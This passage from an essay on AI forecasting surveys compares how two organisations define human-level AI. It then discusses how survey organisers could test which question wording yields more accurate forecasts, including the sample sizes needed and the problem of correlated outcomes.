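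The two organisations also describe the long-term milestone differently. Epoch AI uses the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, which covers every task, and says this seems to include robotics. The AI Futures Project describes it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Someone who expects robots to lag behind software could give dates many years apart for the two, so even the participants' median of 2030 is hard to interpret.

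### Testing which wording is more accurate

Survey organisers could eventually learn which wordings produce better forecasts by using questions with resolution rules. For example, it is still unclear whether researchers forecast AI milestones more accurately when asked how likely a milestone is by a given year, or when asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability. An organiser could test this on milestones that might arrive within a year or two by giving each format to half of the respondents and comparing their scores.

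A few milestones would not be enough to show which wording produces more accurate forecasts. Suppose one wording leads people to give events a 50 percent chance, another leads them to say 60 percent, and 60 percent of such events happen. The second wording is more accurate overall, but the first will score better on the 40 percent of events that don't happen. The organiser would need about 190 independent events to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60 percent from one of 50 percent.

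LEAP will ask roughly that many questions in its planned three years, but many of them won't resolve until 2030 or 2040. The outcomes are also correlated. One unusually strong model can break records in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity in the same week, which would make every wording that led people to expect more progress look more accurate at once. For a fair comparison, the organiser would have to include questions that depend on different things, such as chip exports, company revenue and new laws, and keep asking them through years of both slow and fast progress.
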